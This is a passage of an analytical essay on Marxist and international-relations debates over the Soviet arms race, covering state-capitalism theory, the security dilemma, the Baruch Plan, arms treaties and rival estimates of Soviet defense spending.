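Mandel replied that a tank manufacturer also makes profits and buys machinery with them, so the capital reappears in the arms industry. He and Kidron read the same American figures differently. Kidron's table put pre-tax profits at 49.0 percent of net working capital in 1950 and 40.8 percent in 1967, which he called more or less level. Mandel compared the best years of each boom and saw a clear decline, from 49.0 to 43.6 and then 38.4 percent. But his last figure, an average of 43.1 percent for 1965 to 1967, was higher than the one before it. By 1977 Kidron had doubts too, arguing that the state and private capital had merged so far that arms spending was one of capital's costs and no longer a drain from the system.

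The dispute about the Soviet Union depends on Kidron's idea that arms spending on each side gave the other a reason to continue, not on whether tanks kept up American profits. But Kidron also noticed that British business had been trying to cut the country's defense burden since 1953, because German firms were winning Britain's export markets. Germany and Japan spent little on arms, and Choonara argues that they gained from selling to a world economy that other countries' arms spending kept booming. So commercial rivalry was pushing Britain to spend less on arms while military rivalry was pushing it to spend more. Cliff had said it made no difference which kind of rivalry a state faced. Both kinds do give a state a reason to modernize its factories, but they can have opposite effects on its arms budget.

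### Howl's answer about the mechanism

Mandel had asked "through what economic mechanism" the arms race governed Soviet development. Howl (1990), in *The law of value and the USSR*, answered that the mechanism was political, and that Soviet officials compared their country's productivity with that of the United States and made decisions accordingly. He quoted Soviet economists making such comparisons. Abel Aganbegyan put Soviet productivity at between a third and two-fifths of the American level. V. Kossov wrote that industrial labor productivity had risen from 44 percent of the American level in 1960 to 55 percent in 1986, while agricultural labor productivity had long been stuck at 20 to 25 percent.

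These figures show that officials worried about falling behind. They also support Mandel's argument, because Firm B in the shoe example could not have lasted 26 years at about half of its rival's productivity, while the Soviet state could by giving its people less to consume. Howl's answer is a believable account of competitive compulsion, but it depends on what a government fears and decides, whereas the law of value is supposed to work without anyone deciding anything.

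Howl agreed that a workers' state would have to arm against military threats. He thought the difference was that workers would decide for themselves to consume less, and would weigh their own country's needs against those of workers elsewhere. They might share the burden more fairly than Stalin did, or accept more risk. But letting workers decide would not have changed the number of American missiles, so it is hard to see why a democratic Soviet Union would have needed far fewer missiles to feel safe.

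Mandel's better argument against Cliff's side concerned Stalin's methods. He wrote that forced collectivization and excessive investment had disorganized heavy industry and left the country weaker against the West than Trotsky's program would have. If so, competition can't explain those policies, which Mandel blamed on the bureaucracy's defense of its privileges. But Harman had already pointed out in 1969 that no official's privileges required hundreds of millions of tons of iron and steel. The evidence from the 1930s supports both points, since foreign rivalry explains the steel output better than it explains how the workers who produced it were treated.

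### Rome, Carthage and the two conditions

If an arms race were enough to make the rivals capitalist, capitalism would be thousands of years old. Mandel gave the examples of Rome and Carthage, Venice and Byzantium, and feudal lords who fought over land. None of them had to keep reinvesting in better methods of production.

Harman agreed that Rome and Carthage were not capitalist, and explained that their rivalry did not continually change how Romans worked. The Romans did copy their enemy when they had to. According to the Greek historian Polybius, they modelled their first large war fleet, built around 260 BC, on a captured Carthaginian ship. But Roman farmers did not have to get new ploughs whenever Carthaginian farmers did.

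Ancient China is a harder case for Harman. In the fourth century BC the kingdom of Qin, at war with several others, reorganized its farming and its whole society for fighting. Its minister Shang Yang registered households, rewarded peasants who grew more grain, and gave soldiers rank according to the enemy heads they took. Other kingdoms made similar reforms, and Qin had conquered them all by 221 BC. Military rivalry changed production a great deal long before capitalism, although through occasional reforms rather than a steady stream of new machines.

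In *Theories of Russia*, Barker defined capitalism as the combination of two conditions. Workers are separated from the means of production, and competition governs the people who control them. He argued that workers in control would not condemn themselves to misery for the sake of accumulation, and that rulers without competitors would have no motive to expand forever. Barker offered this as a general definition, not as a reply about the ancient world, but it rules out many of the older cases, because most medieval peasants worked plots of land with their own tools, and so did the peasants of Qin.

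It doesn't rule out slavery. Slaves on a Roman estate controlled nothing, so the estate meets the first condition. Barker himself, following Marx, counted US slave plantations as capitalist because they produced for the world market. To exclude Rome, he would have to say that its rulers faced the wrong kind of competition, which returns to Harman's argument and its difficulties.

Cliff's defenders also disagreed about whether Soviet workers sold their labor power. Cliff had said that a worker with only one possible employer does not really do so. Barker accepted this but thought it didn't undermine the theory, since even slaves could work for capitalists. Howl thought capitalism did require wage labor, and that Cliff had underestimated how much of it the Soviet Union had. Soviet workers changed jobs more often than Western ones, managers hoarded labor, and oil workers in Siberia could earn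 up to three times the national average. On either view, the workers had no say in how much of their product went into steel mills, which is enough to meet Barker's first condition.

Barker's history is more useful than his definition. He argued that from about the second quarter of the nineteenth century, industrial powers threatened every ruling class that had not industrialized. Such a class could either submit or industrialize. Egypt's rulers tried to industrialize and failed. Prussia's succeeded, as did a section of Japan's feudal ruling class, which seized the state after the arrival of an American gunboat made the threat clear. This history explains why military rivalry began to require constant accumulation. Armies had come to depend on factories. But that dependence is at least as much a fact about weapons as about capitalism. Two non-capitalist countries that had steel mills and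 feared each other would have the same reason to keep expanding their industry.

### Waste, shortages and the missing slumps

In a capitalist slump, shops are full of goods that people can't afford and workers lose their jobs. The Soviet Union had full employment, empty shelves and a great deal of waste. Mandel argued in 1990 that a shortage of useful things was the opposite of a capitalist crisis. His example was chemical fertilizer. The Soviet Union produced more of it than any other country but lost over half in transit.

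Harman (1990), in *Criticism which does not withstand the test of logic*, replied that shortages and slumps can both come from trying to invest more than an economy has the resources for. Suppose a country has enough cement and labor to build ten steel mills in five years, and its government starts fifteen because its rivals are ahead. All fifteen run short of cement. The government halts some, moves their workers to the others and cuts the production of consumer goods. Once some mills open, growth picks up and the government starts too many projects again. In a market economy, the same overinvestment would drive up costs until the weakest firms closed, followed by their suppliers.

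He had evidence of such cycles. Growth fluctuated more in Czechoslovakia than in France during the 1950s and 1960s, and output fell in Yugoslavia in 1951–52 and 1967. Soviet growth also slowed, according to official figures, from 11.3 percent a year in 1951–55 to 5.7 percent in 1971–75. So Mandel was wrong to describe growth under planning as regular. But this doesn't show that foreign rivalry caused the cycles. The Hungarian economist János Kornai, in *Economics of Shortage* (1980), traced shortages to the "soft budget constraint". Managers knew the state would cover their losses, so they asked for as much material, labor and investment as they could get. This would leave too many mills half-built even in a country without foreign rivals.

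Hillel Ticktin, the founding editor of the journal *Critique*, went further and treated waste as the central feature of the Soviet economy. He argued that the country had neither a market nor a real plan. Officials could give orders but had little control over what happened in the factories. Workers could not organize, but they could work slowly and carelessly because their managers badly needed them. A factory might deliver all its tractors on time to a farm that then needed a workshop of mechanics to keep them running. Ticktin concluded that the system was neither capitalist nor socialist and could not last.

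Harman objected that a country which produced mainly waste could not have defeated Nazi Germany or matched American weapons for decades. He added that some estimates of waste in the West were higher than the 30 or 40 percent that Mandel gave for the Soviet Union. The first point is strong, but the second is weaker because critics of Western waste were largely counting things such as advertising and arms, rather than defective goods such as tractors that wouldn't start.

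Another group held that the Soviet Union was a new kind of class society, bureaucratic collectivism, in which officials jointly owned the economy through their control of the state. Its main advocate was the American Max Shachtman, who had broken with Trotsky in 1940. This view is consistent with the absence of slumps, since a new system need not behave like capitalism. Shachtman thought officials expanded production to increase their own wealth, privileges and power. Howl's complaint that this explained nothing is too harsh, but "power" doesn't distinguish a ruler who arms out of fear from one who arms to take his neighbor's land, and the two would react very differently if the neighbor disarmed.

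The British journal *Aufheben* tried to keep Ticktin's observations while calling the Soviet Union capitalist. In the last part of *What was the USSR* it proposed that value existed there in a deformed form. On this account, a late-developing country had to protect its industry from the world market to build it up at all. The government kept wage labor and the drive to expand production, but stopped money from working as it does in a market economy, where a customer can refuse a bad tractor and buy elsewhere. A Soviet farm had to accept what the plan sent, so the factory could keep expanding while the usefulness of its products lagged behind. This fits the evidence of bad quality better than Cliff's theory does. It also makes foreign rivals the reason for protecting industry, without requiring them to set a standard for every factory.

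### States with no authority above them

These writers all asked what kind of society the Soviet Union was, but Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, explained rivalry between states without asking that question. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he started from the fact that states have no government above them. Each has to look after its own safety because nobody else will reliably do so. States that do this badly suffer for it, so states tend to copy the methods they see working best.

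Waltz's main example was Prussia, which defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. The other large continental European powers and Japan soon copied its general staff, the permanent body of officers who planned its wars. Britain and the United States did not because, Waltz argued, they were outside the immediate competition. He also cited the German admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who argued that Germany could challenge Britain at sea only with weapons and theories like Britain's own.

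Waltz thought revolutionary governments gave in to the same pressure. Trotsky, as the first Soviet foreign minister, had expected to issue a few revolutionary proclamations and then close the office. By 1922 Lenin was sending a well-dressed diplomat to a conference in Genoa and warning him to avoid big words.

Waltz borrowed the idea from economics, and it closely resembles the shoe example. France set up a general staff without being ordered to, just as Firm B buys machines. But Waltz's argument doesn't depend on wages, profits or labor time, so it applies to Rome copying a warship as well as to a Soviet steel mill. He similarly objected that Lenin's theory blamed capitalism for imperialism, which is much older than capitalism.

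His theory has gaps too. Firms often fail, but states, as Waltz acknowledged, rarely disappear, so a state can do badly for much longer than a firm can. The theory also gives little idea of how much a government will spend on arms. The lack of a common authority over states can't explain why the Soviet Union was cutting its army in 1925 but spending 17 percent of its output on arms in 1940, because there was no such authority in either year.

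### When the pressure eases

Robert Jervis, another American political scientist, had taken up this problem a year earlier in the article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. For example, a country that builds tanks because it fears invasion could also use them to invade, and its neighbor has to judge by the tanks because it can't see the country's intentions.

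Jervis argued that how severe the dilemma is depends mainly on two things. One is whether attack or defense has the advantage. He asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces capable of attack.

In an invented example, two states each spend 12 on arms, and each treats all of the other's arms as a possible threat. If one unit of defense offsets two of attack, a state that faces 12 needs only 6. Its rival then needs only 3, and both can keep cutting until they reach whatever they need for other purposes. If it takes three units of defense to offset two of attack, a state that faces 12 needs 18. Its rival then needs 27, and the first state needs more than 40. Spending can rise this way even if neither government is aggressive. The earlier illustration of a poor state that had to match its rival's 12 assumed a ratio of one to one,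 and either of these ratios would have given a very different result.

The dilemma also depends on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A state can't invade a neighbor with fortifications, so building them makes it safer without frightening anyone. The dilemma nearly disappears when defense has the advantage and states can recognize defensive weapons. But if attack has the advantage and everyone's weapons look alike, even states that want only to be left alone will race to arm. Jervis thought that before the First World War many governments wrongly believed they were in this last situation and expected a quick attack to win.

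He listed other things that help. A state that could survive being cheated can afford to take a chance on an agreement. So can one that would see its rival's preparations in good time, or that has a lot to gain if both sides hold back. Nuclear weapons might ease the dilemma as well, because a country that can retaliate after any attack doesn't need to match its rival missile for missile. (The superpowers still built far more of them than this reasoning required.)

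None of these conditions depends on who owns the factories. They also leave more room for improvement than Waltz did. He did not think world government was a solution, because states would prepare for a civil war over who would control it.

### Communist states against each other

If capitalism causes military rivalry, the remedy is to end capitalism everywhere, since a single country that ends it will still have capitalist enemies. If the cause is the lack of a common authority over states, separate socialist states would also be rivals. The revolution Bukharin hoped for in 1915 would have removed both causes, but the revolutions that actually happened left the world divided into separate states.

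The Soviet Union and China are the best available test of whether state control ends rivalry between states. Both had Communist governments, state-owned industry and central plans, and they signed a treaty of alliance in 1950. By the end of the decade their leaders were quarrelling over doctrine, how to deal with the United States and who should lead the Communist movement. In 1959 the Soviet Union broke a promise to help China build an atomic bomb, and in 1960 it withdrew its technical experts. China tested its own bomb in 1964. Over the next ten years the Soviet army more than doubled its divisions near the Chinese border. Soviet and Chinese soldiers fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March 1969, and that August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites.

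The rivalry affected accumulation as well as arms. From 1964 China put a large share of its investment into the Third Front, a program that built steel mills, arms factories and railways in remote inland provinces that an invader would have trouble reaching. Many of the sites made no economic sense. China began the program mainly because it feared the United States, which was stepping up its war in Vietnam, and the Soviet threat then became a second reason for it. So China was holding down consumption to build heavy industry partly because it feared another country that had also abolished private ownership.

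This did not surprise Harman, who regarded both countries as state capitalist and wrote in 1969 that Russia and China were each orienting their economies to defense against the other. Mandel had more to explain, since he believed that the working class had overthrown capitalism in both countries. He could blame the bureaucracies that ran them, but then he would have to accept that rulers can be drawn into an arms race without being capitalists. Waltz's theory covers the case without adjustment, at least once the two had become enemies.

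The test therefore can't show whether Harman or Waltz is right. Harman would accept only rivalry between states that workers really controlled as evidence against him, and no two such states have ever existed side by side for long. The split does count against the more common belief that state ownership, planning and a shared ideology will keep countries from arming against each other. Communist Vietnam also invaded Communist Cambodia at the end of 1978, and China invaded Vietnam a few weeks later.

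Waltz's theory also has trouble explaining how the quarrel started. The United States was stronger than either country and hostile to both, so the theory implies they should have stayed together. They fell out largely over doctrine and leadership, and the military threat grew out of that dispute. The lack of a common authority allowed the quarrel to become an arms race, but didn't cause the quarrel itself.

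China and the Soviet Union also ended their rivalry without needing a common authority above them. In 1985 China announced that it would cut its army by a million men. The Soviet Union later agreed to withdraw troops from Mongolia, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, visited Beijing in May 1989 to restore normal relations. China had begun market reforms by then, but the Soviet government still owned nearly all Soviet industry, and both countries still had one-party rule and nuclear weapons. Each government had come to believe that the other was less likely to attack, and each wanted to move money from its military to other uses.

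## 1945–1991: What the Cold War shows about rivalry between planned and market economies

The Soviet Union's main rival throughout the Cold War was the United States, where private companies owned most industry. Nuclear weapons were an exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the US government owned the bomb material, the plants that made it and the finished warheads. It hired companies to run many of the plants, but none could build and sell its own bombs. So from 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the nuclear race was between two state monopolies.

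### How the Soviet Union got the bomb

Soviet spies had reported on British and American atomic research since 1941, and Stalin's government began a small project of its own in 1942. Radchenko's *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?* describes how Stalin set up a Special Committee under his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, for an all-out effort. Thousands of prisoners worked in mines and on building sites, and geologists looked for uranium from Siberia to North Korea. In January 1946 Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the project's chief scientist, to work quickly from what the spies had stolen rather than look for a specifically Russian design.

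Holloway, in *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, says that Soviet leaders saw the bombing of Hiroshima as directed against them. Radchenko doubts that it frightened Stalin much. In November 1945 Stalin told the Polish Communist leader Władysław Gomułka, "Not atomic bombs, but armies decide about the war", and Radchenko thinks he wanted the bomb mainly as a mark of great-power status. The desire for status is a weaker motive than fear of defeat, but it depends just as much on having rivals. The Soviet Union, ruined by the war, is unlikely to have begun a bomb program in 1945 if the Americans had not already built a bomb.

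The Americans reacted in the same way. President Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb in January 1950, five months after the Soviet test. The United States tested one in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed a year later (Ellman 2022, *Russia as a great power*). Both governments also worried that their weapons designers would become complacent without competition at home. The United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, partly to compete with the original at Los Alamos, and the Soviet Union set up a second laboratory in 1955.

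The table gives approximate numbers of nuclear warheads. The American figures come from declassified US government records, and the Soviet figures are estimates by outsiders.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 300 | 5 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 |
| 1967 | 31,300 (peak) | 8,000 |
| 1980 | 24,000 | 30,000 |
| 1986 | 23,000 | 40,000 (peak) |

Some estimates put the Soviet peak at 45,000. A few hundred warheads would have been enough to destroy either country's largest cities.

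### The Baruch Plan

Before the nuclear arms race was fully under way, the United States proposed to put atomic energy under international ownership. A board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, recommended this in March 1946. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer shaped much of the board's thinking. Under the plan, an Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every mine, plant and material in the world that a country could use to make bombs.

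According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the board relied less on inspections than on this ownership. If only the Authority could run uranium plants, any national plant would be a violation in itself, and inspectors would not have to prove that a country was secretly diverting material from one. In Bukharin's terms, the Authority would have been a world trust for a single industry.

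Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to negotiate. Baruch kept most of the board's plan but added punishments for violators that no country could veto in the United Nations Security Council. He presented the revised plan in June 1946, in a speech reprinted in the Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy atomic weapons before working out how to check compliance.

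The two plans differed most in which side would have to trust the other first, and so which stood to lose more if the other cheated. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet mines and plants to outside control while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject all verification. Molotov suggested adding permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and Stalin agreed. But Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain "Stalin would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". In 1946 a Soviet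 diplomat had privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to follow its own policies without outside control.

The Americans did not offer to change their basic plan either. They were sending their soldiers home from Europe and counted on the bomb to offset the large Soviet army there. According to a history of Y-12, the uranium plant in Tennessee, the United States kept making bomb material and weapons throughout the talks. On December 31 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept it from taking effect.

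The plan failed for the reasons Bukharin had given in 1915 for doubting that a world trust would ever form. The two sides were unequal, the weaker one expected to catch up within a few years, and neither could be sure that the other would keep its word. The difference in ownership between the two economies explains little of the failure. If the Soviet Union had been the one with the bomb, it is easy to imagine each government defending the other's plan.

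### The treaties

The first major limits on nuclear arsenals came in 1972, when the Soviet Union had about as many long-range missiles as the United States. One treaty allowed each country only two missile-defense sites. An accompanying agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. It did not limit warheads per missile, so both countries put several on each and their long-range arsenals kept growing. A 1979 agreement set equal ceilings on launchers. The US Senate never approved it, though both governments largely kept to it for some years.

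Actual cuts came later, after the two countries agreed in 1987 to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. In July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, they agreed to a limit of 6,000 long-range warheads each under the treaty's counting rules.

The dates partly support Bukharin's view that lasting agreements need rough equality. But in 1987 the Soviet Union accepted much larger cuts than the United States, which shows that the two sides don't have to give up equal amounts. Better information also helped. By 1972 each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and in 1987 the Soviet government accepted inspectors on its territory, which it had resisted for decades. Neither country had to change who owned its industry to reach these agreements.

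### How large was the Soviet defense burden?

The Soviet government went to great lengths to hide what share of output went to the military, a figure needed to judge how much the arms race strained the economy. Its published budget gave defense 17 or 18 billion rubles every year through the 1970s, which was under 3 percent of output by 1980. Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, calls this "a transparent lie". Officials had moved weapons purchases and military research to other parts of the budget. Gorbachev later wrote that only two or three people had access to the real data.

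The CIA therefore made its own estimate. Its analysts used intelligence to count tanks, aircraft, soldiers and so on, worked out what each would cost in the United States, and added up the costs in dollars. They then converted the total to rubles to see what share of the Soviet economy it took.

In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its ruble estimate of Soviet defense spending, which raised its estimate of the share of Soviet output spent on defense from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent. It had obtained a secret Soviet figure of 50 billion rubles for 1970, more than twice its own, though it said it was already revising its prices and would have raised the estimate anyway. Its *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles* (1977) put spending at 40–45 billion rubles in 1970 and 52–57 billion in 1976.

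The analysts had concluded that each tank cost the Soviet economy far more than they had thought, not that there were thousands more tanks. In the earlier example, a tank took Soviet workers 2,000 hours and American workers 1,000, and the CIA had in effect been assuming a much smaller gap. The revision made the Soviet economy look weaker without changing how strong the army looked.

The revision also partly explained what the CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* calls the "GNP paradox". The Soviet economy was about half the size of the American one and supported military programs at least as large, yet the two countries seemed to spend about the same share of their gross national product (GNP, a measure of total output) on these programs.

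Comparisons of Soviet and American military spending depend partly on whose prices one uses. Suppose the Soviet army has four soldiers and one tank, and the American army has two soldiers and two tanks. If a soldier costs $10 and a tank $20, each army costs $60. But in the Soviet Union, conscripts are cheap and machinery is expensive. If a soldier costs 2 rubles there and a tank 20, the Soviet army costs 28 rubles, while the American army would cost 44. So the Soviet army costs as much as the American one in dollars, but less than two-thirds as much in rubles.

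Harrison collects the rival estimates for 1980, including some by independent scholars such as Dmitri Steinberg and William Lee, a former CIA employee who became one of the agency's harshest critics.

| Source of the estimate for 1980 | Billion rubles | Share of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| Published Soviet budget | 17.1 | 2.8% |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 48.7 | 7.9% |
| Soviet figures released after 1989 | 48.9 | 7.9% |
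| Steinberg | 81.2 | 13.1% |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
| Lee | 93–106 | 15.0–17.1% |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency | 96–107 | 15.5–17.3% |

Even complete Soviet accounts would not settle the matter. The state subsidized arms factories and their suppliers, so the army paid much less for a tank than it cost to make. Harrison calculates from Steinberg's figures that in 1988 a ruble spent on weapons bought what would have cost 2.3 rubles without the subsidies. This helps explain why the figures released after 1989 are so low. It is also unclear what should count as military spending. An airfield or a truck factory may serve both the army and civilians, and some writers counted most of the Soviet economy as military.

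Harrison's new evidence, if genuine, would mean that all these estimates are too low. It is a photocopy of thirteen typed pages that reached the economist Peter Wiles, unsolicited, in 1991 or 1992. The document is dated January 7, 1981, and bears the signature of Boris Konoplev, a regional party leader. It puts military spending in 1980 at 165.6 billion rubles. Harrison removes items that other countries would not count and gets 138.1 billion, or between 22 and 25 percent of GNP, a share similar to Germany's and Japan's in 1939.

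The document's figures look too neat to be real spending. Spending rises by exactly 6.36 billion rubles in each of three successive years, and upkeep of the armed forces takes exactly 40 percent of the five-year total. It is also unclear why the government would give such secret figures to Konoplev, who chaired a parliamentary committee on housing. Harrison suspects that the defense ministry gave his staff only rough percentages to work from. He scores the document on four tests of authenticity and gives it 21 points out of 40, with none for corroboration from other sources. He compares the total score to tossing a coin.

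Harrison advises his readers to suspend judgment on the document, and the argument about compulsion doesn't depend on it. Even at 8 percent, the Soviet burden in 1980 was well above the American one of about 5 percent. The poorer country carried the heavier burden, as in the illustration of a state with half its rival's output. It is much less certain that the burden was heavy enough to ruin the Soviet economy.

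### Might or output

Kontorovich's case that Stalin built heavy industry for military purposes is part of a broader argument. *What did the Soviet Rulers Maximise?* (Kontorovich and Wein, 2009) argues that Soviet rulers' main objective was military might rather than total output. A planner who cared only about total output would value a million rubles' worth of rifles no more than a million rubles' worth of unwanted hats. According to the book chapter *Civilianizing the Objectives of the Planners*, Soviet sources described growth as a means to two goals, military strength and popular wellbeing.

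This fits Cliff's claim that the Soviet state wanted tanks to compete with other states, but it fits Hilferding's view equally well, since a dictator who simply enjoys power also wants tanks.

The two explanations lead to different predictions mainly when a rival weakens, so the best evidence would come from a time when the United States cut back and the Soviet Union could choose how to respond.

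### Did Soviet spending follow American spending?

American military spending fell by roughly a third, after inflation, between the height of the Vietnam War in 1968 and the mid-1970s. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* reports a joint estimate by the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency that Soviet military spending grew by nearly half between 1965 and 1975. Soviet growth began to slow in 1974, and American spending started to rise again a few years later. A CIA comparison found that the Soviet military effort, measured in dollars, was 50 percent larger than the American one in 1976. By 1983 the gap had narrowed to about 15 percent.

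Soviet military spending grew faster when the United States was cutting its own, and more slowly when US spending picked up. Harold Brown, the US defense secretary, told Congress in 1979, "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build." The claim that rivalry compelled Soviet military spending therefore fails if it is judged by whether that spending rose and fell with US spending from year to year.

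That test is too simple, though, because a government that is far behind has reason to keep building until it draws level, even if its rival pauses. In 1960 the United States had more than eleven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and two years later Soviet leaders had to back down in the Cuban missile crisis. A drive to catch up would explain both the growth of the 1960s and the slowdown after 1974. Robert Gates, then deputy director of the CIA, suggested that by the mid-1970s Soviet leaders may have seen the foreign threat as manageable and their weapons purchases as sufficient. They also had to think about Britain, France, West Germany and, after their split with China, a long and hostile eastern border.

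The Soviet Union passed the United States in warheads in the late 1970s and then added at least another 10,000, so catching up does not explain the whole buildup. The former Soviet intelligence officer Vitaly Shlykov coined the term "structural militarization" for an economy that stayed organized for war over decades. Ellman explains that its features included stocks of weapons far beyond any real military requirement. Soviet planners had good reason in 1941 to want factories that could make thousands of tanks a year, but by 1980 the country was still making tanks partly because such factories existed.

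Biological weapons provide a clearer test. President Nixon ended the American program to develop them in 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned them but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet government then greatly expanded its own program in secret. Some Soviet scientists in the program later said their superiors had told them the Americans were still developing such weapons. Whether or not Soviet leaders believed this, American weapons were not the cause of the expansion. If they believed it, they were responding to an imagined threat, much as Soviet leaders had in the war scare of 1927, and otherwise they were seeking an advantage.

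Researchers have also tried to measure how much each side reacted to the other. Many started from equations by Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who had driven an ambulance in the First World War. In Richardson's model, a country's arms change each year by

*k* × (rival's arms) − *a* × (own arms) + *g*

where *k* measures how strongly it reacts to the rival, *a* how much the cost of its own arms holds it back, and *g* its grievances or ambitions. Suppose *k* is 0.3, *a* is 0.2 and *g* is 2, and the country has 90 units of arms to its rival's 100. It will add 30 − 18 + 2, or 14 units. If the rival cuts its arms to 50, the sum becomes 15 − 18 + 2, and the country sheds one unit instead. If *k* were zero, the rival's cut would make no difference.

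Researchers who fitted such models to Soviet and American budgets often found that *k* was small or changed with the years they chose. Thomas Cusack and Michael Ward concluded in 1981 that domestic politics and economics explained the military spending of the United States, the Soviet Union and China better than their rivals' arms did. This is evidence against compulsion, but the data were poor. There were only about thirty yearly observations, and the Soviet figures were estimates that the CIA had recently doubled.

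The method can also miss a real reaction. John Williams and Michael McGinnis pointed out in 1988 that governments try to anticipate each other. If each expects the other to spend 5 percent more next year, both raise their budgets at the same time, and a statistician who checks whether one budget follows the other finds no sign of a reaction.

The decisions about particular weapons are more informative than the budgets. Stalin set up the Special Committee and Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb within months of a rival's success. A government could react quickly to a new kind of weapon while its total spending hardly changed. So rivalry strongly influenced what the Soviet Union built and when, but it had much less influence on how many weapons the country built and little on when it stopped.

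### Why the Soviet Union cut back

Gorbachev became leader in March 1985. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 soldiers and 10,000 tanks within two years, whether or not the West did the same. The next year he let the Communist governments of eastern Europe fall without sending in troops.

Gorbachev was slower to cut the military budget. Harrison quotes two insiders, one a former head of Soviet state planning, who wrote that defense spending, adjusted for inflation, kept rising until 1988–89. So the budget was still growing when he signed the missile treaty of 1987.

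Political scientists disagree about whether a weakening economy forced Gorbachev to retreat or new ideas persuaded him. Trachtenberg's *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* (2014) reviews the dispute. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued that the Soviet economy turned sharply for the worse in the mid-1970s and that leaders needed several years to recognize the trend. In their account, Soviet leaders understood by the early 1980s that the country was falling behind, and this led to Gorbachev's policy.

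Mark Kramer, a historian of the Cold War, answered that Soviet leaders had understood the decline before Gorbachev. Records of Politburo meetings from 1980 show them repeatedly worrying about Soviet power, yet none of the three leaders before Gorbachev would have considered his reforms. If they knew about the decline and did not retreat, Kramer reasoned, something else must explain why Gorbachev did. Brooks and Wohlforth replied that the earlier leaders had begun to retreat by capping the growth of military spending and ruling out an invasion of Poland.

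Trachtenberg thinks Poland is the best test. In 1981 the independent trade union Solidarity was threatening Communist rule there. At a Politburo meeting that December, Yuri Andropov, the head of the secret police, said that Soviet troops would not go in even if Solidarity took control of the country. He worried about Western economic sanctions and said the Soviet Union had to think of itself first, and nobody contradicted him. The Polish government declared martial law three days later, so the Soviet leaders never had to prove that they would stay out.

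Trachtenberg goes further than Brooks and Wohlforth, arguing that Soviet leaders had known about their economic problem since the late 1960s and that it may have made their foreign policy more moderate from then on. By one CIA estimate, the Soviet economy peaked at 57 percent of the size of the American economy in 1970. The invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 fits his view poorly, although it was a much smaller undertaking than invading Poland would have been.

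This evidence shows that economic weakness made even conservative leaders more cautious. But giving up eastern Europe was a much bigger step than declining to invade Poland, and governments can react to falling behind in different ways. In the early 1930s Stalin reacted by restricting consumption further. Gorbachev faced a smaller gap and decided that the country needed less military power than his predecessors had thought. The economy gave him a strong reason to change something, but his ideas greatly influenced what he changed.

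Nuclear weapons made his choice much safer than it would have been for Stalin, as Jervis's point about retaliation suggests. A country with 40,000 warheads could give up 10,000 tanks without being invaded.

### Did the arms race break the Soviet economy?

Harrison examines a model, based on the economist Murray Wolfson's work, in which the arms race could have ruined the Soviet Union. In this model, the country must pay for enough consumption to keep its people working, enough investment to replace old machines, and enough arms to deter the United States.

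Suppose Soviet output is 100, of which maintaining factories and keeping the people loyal take 80 and deterrence takes 12, leaving a surplus of 8. If the Soviet economy and its civilian needs grow by 1 percent a year, while American military spending and with it the cost of deterrence grow by 3 percent, the surplus is gone after about 26 years. From then on the government has to let its factories wear out, lose its people's loyalty or leave itself open to attack.

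Harrison finds this less plausible on closer inspection. Economies seldom have such exact breaking points. Germany tripled its arms production between 1941 and 1944, while Allied bombers were attacking its cities. Gorbachev relieved the pressure by deciding that deterrence required less, but the economy still began to collapse in 1990. A large military also doesn't necessarily slow growth in the long run. If the resources come out of consumption rather than investment, people live worse than they otherwise would, but their living standards can still rise as fast as before. Harrison concludes that the burden must have mattered, though nobody is sure how.

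### What Marxists made of the collapse

Cliff lived to see the end of the system he had analyzed in 1948. In *Earthquake in the East*, Cliff (1989) compared the events in eastern Europe to the revolutions of 1848 and 1917. In *Revolt against capital*, Harman (1990) argued that many people in the crowds in East Berlin, Sofia and Prague thought they were rebelling against socialism, when their real opponent was capital in its most concentrated form. In *The Storm Breaks*, Harman (1990) claimed that "this theory alone", meaning the theory of state capitalism, could make sense of what had happened.

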